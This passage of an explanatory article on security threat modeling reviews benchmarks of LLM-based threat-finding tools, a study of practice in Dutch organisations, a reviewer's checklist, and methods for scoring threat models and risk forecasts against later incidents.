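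The comparison favours ThreMoLIA in several ways. Adamov and colleagues developed it, and its result for VulnBank merges the output of two configurations. The better configuration alone covered 54 flaws, which would make the total 61 of 70, or 87%. The programs may also have been in the training data of the language model, GPT-5, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk. Most importantly, the score doesn't penalise false threats, so a tool that listed every conceivable flaw would get 100%.

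Other tests give less impressive results. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that identify people by physical features such as their faces. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the humans', but the tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three language models on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The models worked quickly and suggested some plausible threats that weren't on the list, but they lacked experts' depth and reliability.

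The choice of measure can greatly change the result. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) compared threats identified by language models with those in expert threat models of 100 cloud systems. The best model covered 98.7% of the experts' threats when the test used STRIDE categories, but just under 50% when it used ATT&CK techniques. STRIDE has only six categories, so a model can get the category right without identifying the attack. Grofsky (2025) compared more than 8,000 threats from an AI tool, AegisShield, with 243 written by experts and found the two sets similar in meaning. The tool also matched 85.4% of its threats to an ATT&CK technique. Neither result shows how many real flaws the tool would find.

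Tests of intrusion detection have the same problem. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes careful studies that rank the same kinds of algorithm in different orders, and argues that differences in test design are the most likely explanation. A buyer should therefore ask how each vendor measured its tool's score before comparing them.

A threat description can also be correct but useless. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, suggests that a useful description identifies the design flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and is specific to the system. One tool they tried listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although it is a defence. Shostack + Friends' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* criticises a chatbot's list of assets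 for mixing targets, methods of attack and consequences. Shostack considers the result just credible enough to convince a non-expert. He sells threat modeling training, so he has an interest in saying that people still need to learn it, but the list does contain the mistakes he describes.

Most of these tests used models that have since been surpassed, so current tools may do better. Even the older results suggest that AI tools can help find threats people missed. The students in Belgium listed mostly valid threats but missed many, and a tool can quickly suggest more. Someone then has to remove the false and irrelevant suggestions, which is easier than thinking of the missing threats. It is best for people to write their own list first, or they may stop looking once they see a long list from the tool.

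### What organisations do in practice

For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 people at seven large organisations in sectors such as finance, energy and transport. Everyone agreed that teams should revisit their threat models regularly, but most models were made once and rarely updated. The development team usually had to follow up on the results, and it often had more urgent work.

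The organisations also made little use of their own experience. People who respond to security incidents know which attacks happen, but they seldom attended threat modeling sessions because they were too busy. Some security teams had a backlog of important programs to threat model that were already in use, when changing a bad design is much harder. Most organisations avoided making threat modeling compulsory because they expected developers to do it only to meet the requirement.

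Participants said that developers became more aware of security, and one organisation credited threat modeling during a purchase with later preventing a ransomware attack. But participants found it hard to show that threat modeling was effective in general, and one called it "an article of faith".

The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre sponsored the study and supplied the contacts, and most of the people interviewed were advocates of threat modeling. The study included no organisation that had tried threat modeling and given up. This makes the praise less convincing, but it makes the complaints more convincing because advocates have little reason to exaggerate the problems.

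### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can detect some common failures without knowing which threats are real.

| Question | Failure it can reveal | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What changed in the list of sources since the last version, and why? | The team copied last year's list | The same sources in the same words, with no mention of recent incidents |
| Who checked the estimates? | The people who made the estimates also validated them | The checker wrote part of the model or needs its conclusion to be true |
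| Which threats did the team leave out, and why? | There is no record of excluded threats | The document lists only the threats that the team kept |
| Which threat led to each defence? | The team chose the defences first and fitted threats to them | Every threat matches something the organisation already has or wants to buy |
| What date or event will trigger a revision? | Nobody will notice when the model is out of date | "Review as necessary", with no name or date |

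An unchanged list of sources may be correct, so the reviewer should ask what the team checked before keeping it. Even if the sources are the same, their routes of attack may have changed, as they did when ransomware gangs moved from email to VPNs.

A second person should check the team's estimate by making their own before seeing it. If the team says 2% a year and the second person says 20%, they can compare their reference classes to find out why they differ. Using an AI as the second person doesn't guarantee independence. *ThreatForest* (2026) warns that a language model grading another model's work can have the same blind spots. The project has three AI graders look for different things, adds an AI checker that can lower scores but not raise them, and leaves the final check to human experts.

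Without a record of excluded threats, a reviewer can't tell whether the team rejected a threat for a good reason or never thought of it. The reviewer can check by naming three plausible threats that aren't in the model and asking whether the team considered them and, if so, why it left them out.

Threats picked to justify defences the team already wanted are hard to detect, because each threat may be real. The reviewer can show someone else only the threats and ask which defences they would choose. The reviewer can also ask whether the analysis made the team reject a defence it had wanted. In New York, 36% of the proposed measures were already in place. A figure near 100% would have suggested that the staff were justifying what they already had.

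A revision of the threat model should have a scheduled date, a named person to start it, and a list of events that would bring it forward, such as a new supplier or an attack on a similar organisation.

### Scoring old threat models against later incidents

A threat model can pass the whole checklist and still be wrong. To find out, an organisation can compare its old models with what happened afterwards:

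1. Save a dated copy of the model that nobody can edit.
2. Decide in advance what will count as a match. "Hackers steal data" is too vague to get credit for predicting a particular theft.
3. After a year, collect the incidents, the attempts that defences blocked, and any flaws that hired testers found.
4. Have someone who didn't write the model look for each one in the saved copy.

Here is how the web shop might sort a bad year:

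| What happened | In the saved model | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| A customer reused a payment confirmation to get free goods | Listed, with a defence | The defence, which failed |
| A thief sent repeated login requests until the administrator approved one | Left out, on the assumption that the administrator would never do so | The assumption, and every other exclusion that relied on it |
| A delivery company leaked customers' addresses | Not mentioned | The list of sources, which should include suppliers |
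| The website went down for an hour | Listed, and the shop accepted the risk | Nothing, if the loss was about as large as expected |

By a simple count, the shop's threat model matched two of the four events, but the events call for different corrections. The first is a failure of defence rather than of threat modeling. The last may not be a failure, because a shop that prevented every outage would probably be spending too much.

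Threats that did not occur are harder to score. One year without an incident is weak evidence about a rare threat, so it doesn't justify removing that threat from the model. Blocked attempts show that someone is trying, so the five attempted hijackings in New York would count as evidence that the threat was real even though none succeeded.

Organisations with few incidents can learn more from testers, as one of the Dutch participants suggested. If hired testers find 12 flaws and the threat model covered 9 of them, its recall on that test is 75%. With so few flaws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%, so the organisation should combine the results of several tests. At least some of the testers should work without seeing the threat model, because those who have seen it will tend to look for the threats it lists, and the measured recall will be too high. The organisation should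 also record how many threats the model lists, since a model with thousands of entries will match almost any flaw.

Scoring probabilities takes more data. Suppose a group of clinics has made 350 forecasts, each giving the chance that a certain threat would harm a certain clinic within a year. These numbers are invented:

| Estimated chance | Forecasts | Expected incidents | Actual incidents | Actual rate |
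|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 4 | 9 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 11 | 11% |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 12 | 24% |

The clinics underestimated the unlikely threats and overestimated the likely ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the total of 32 incidents was close to the 34 they expected. If the incidents were independent, each error would have only about a 2% chance of arising by luck. The clinics should therefore raise their low estimates and lower their high ones next year.

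The Brier score, the measure from the forecasting tournaments, sums up the clinics' accuracy in one number (lower is better):

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The clinics' estimates | 0.0826 |
| The same 9.1% chance for every threat | 0.0831 |
| The actual rate for each group | 0.0786 |

The clinics' estimates were barely more accurate than giving every threat the same 9.1% chance, which was the average. The clinics ranked the threats correctly, but their highest and lowest estimates were so far off that they lost almost all the benefit of this ranking. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody could have known the average in advance. It would be fairer to use the previous year's average.

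A clinic that made seven forecasts a year would need 50 years to collect 350. Small organisations therefore have to pool their forecasts with others, through an insurer or an industry group, and agree beforehand on what counts as an incident.
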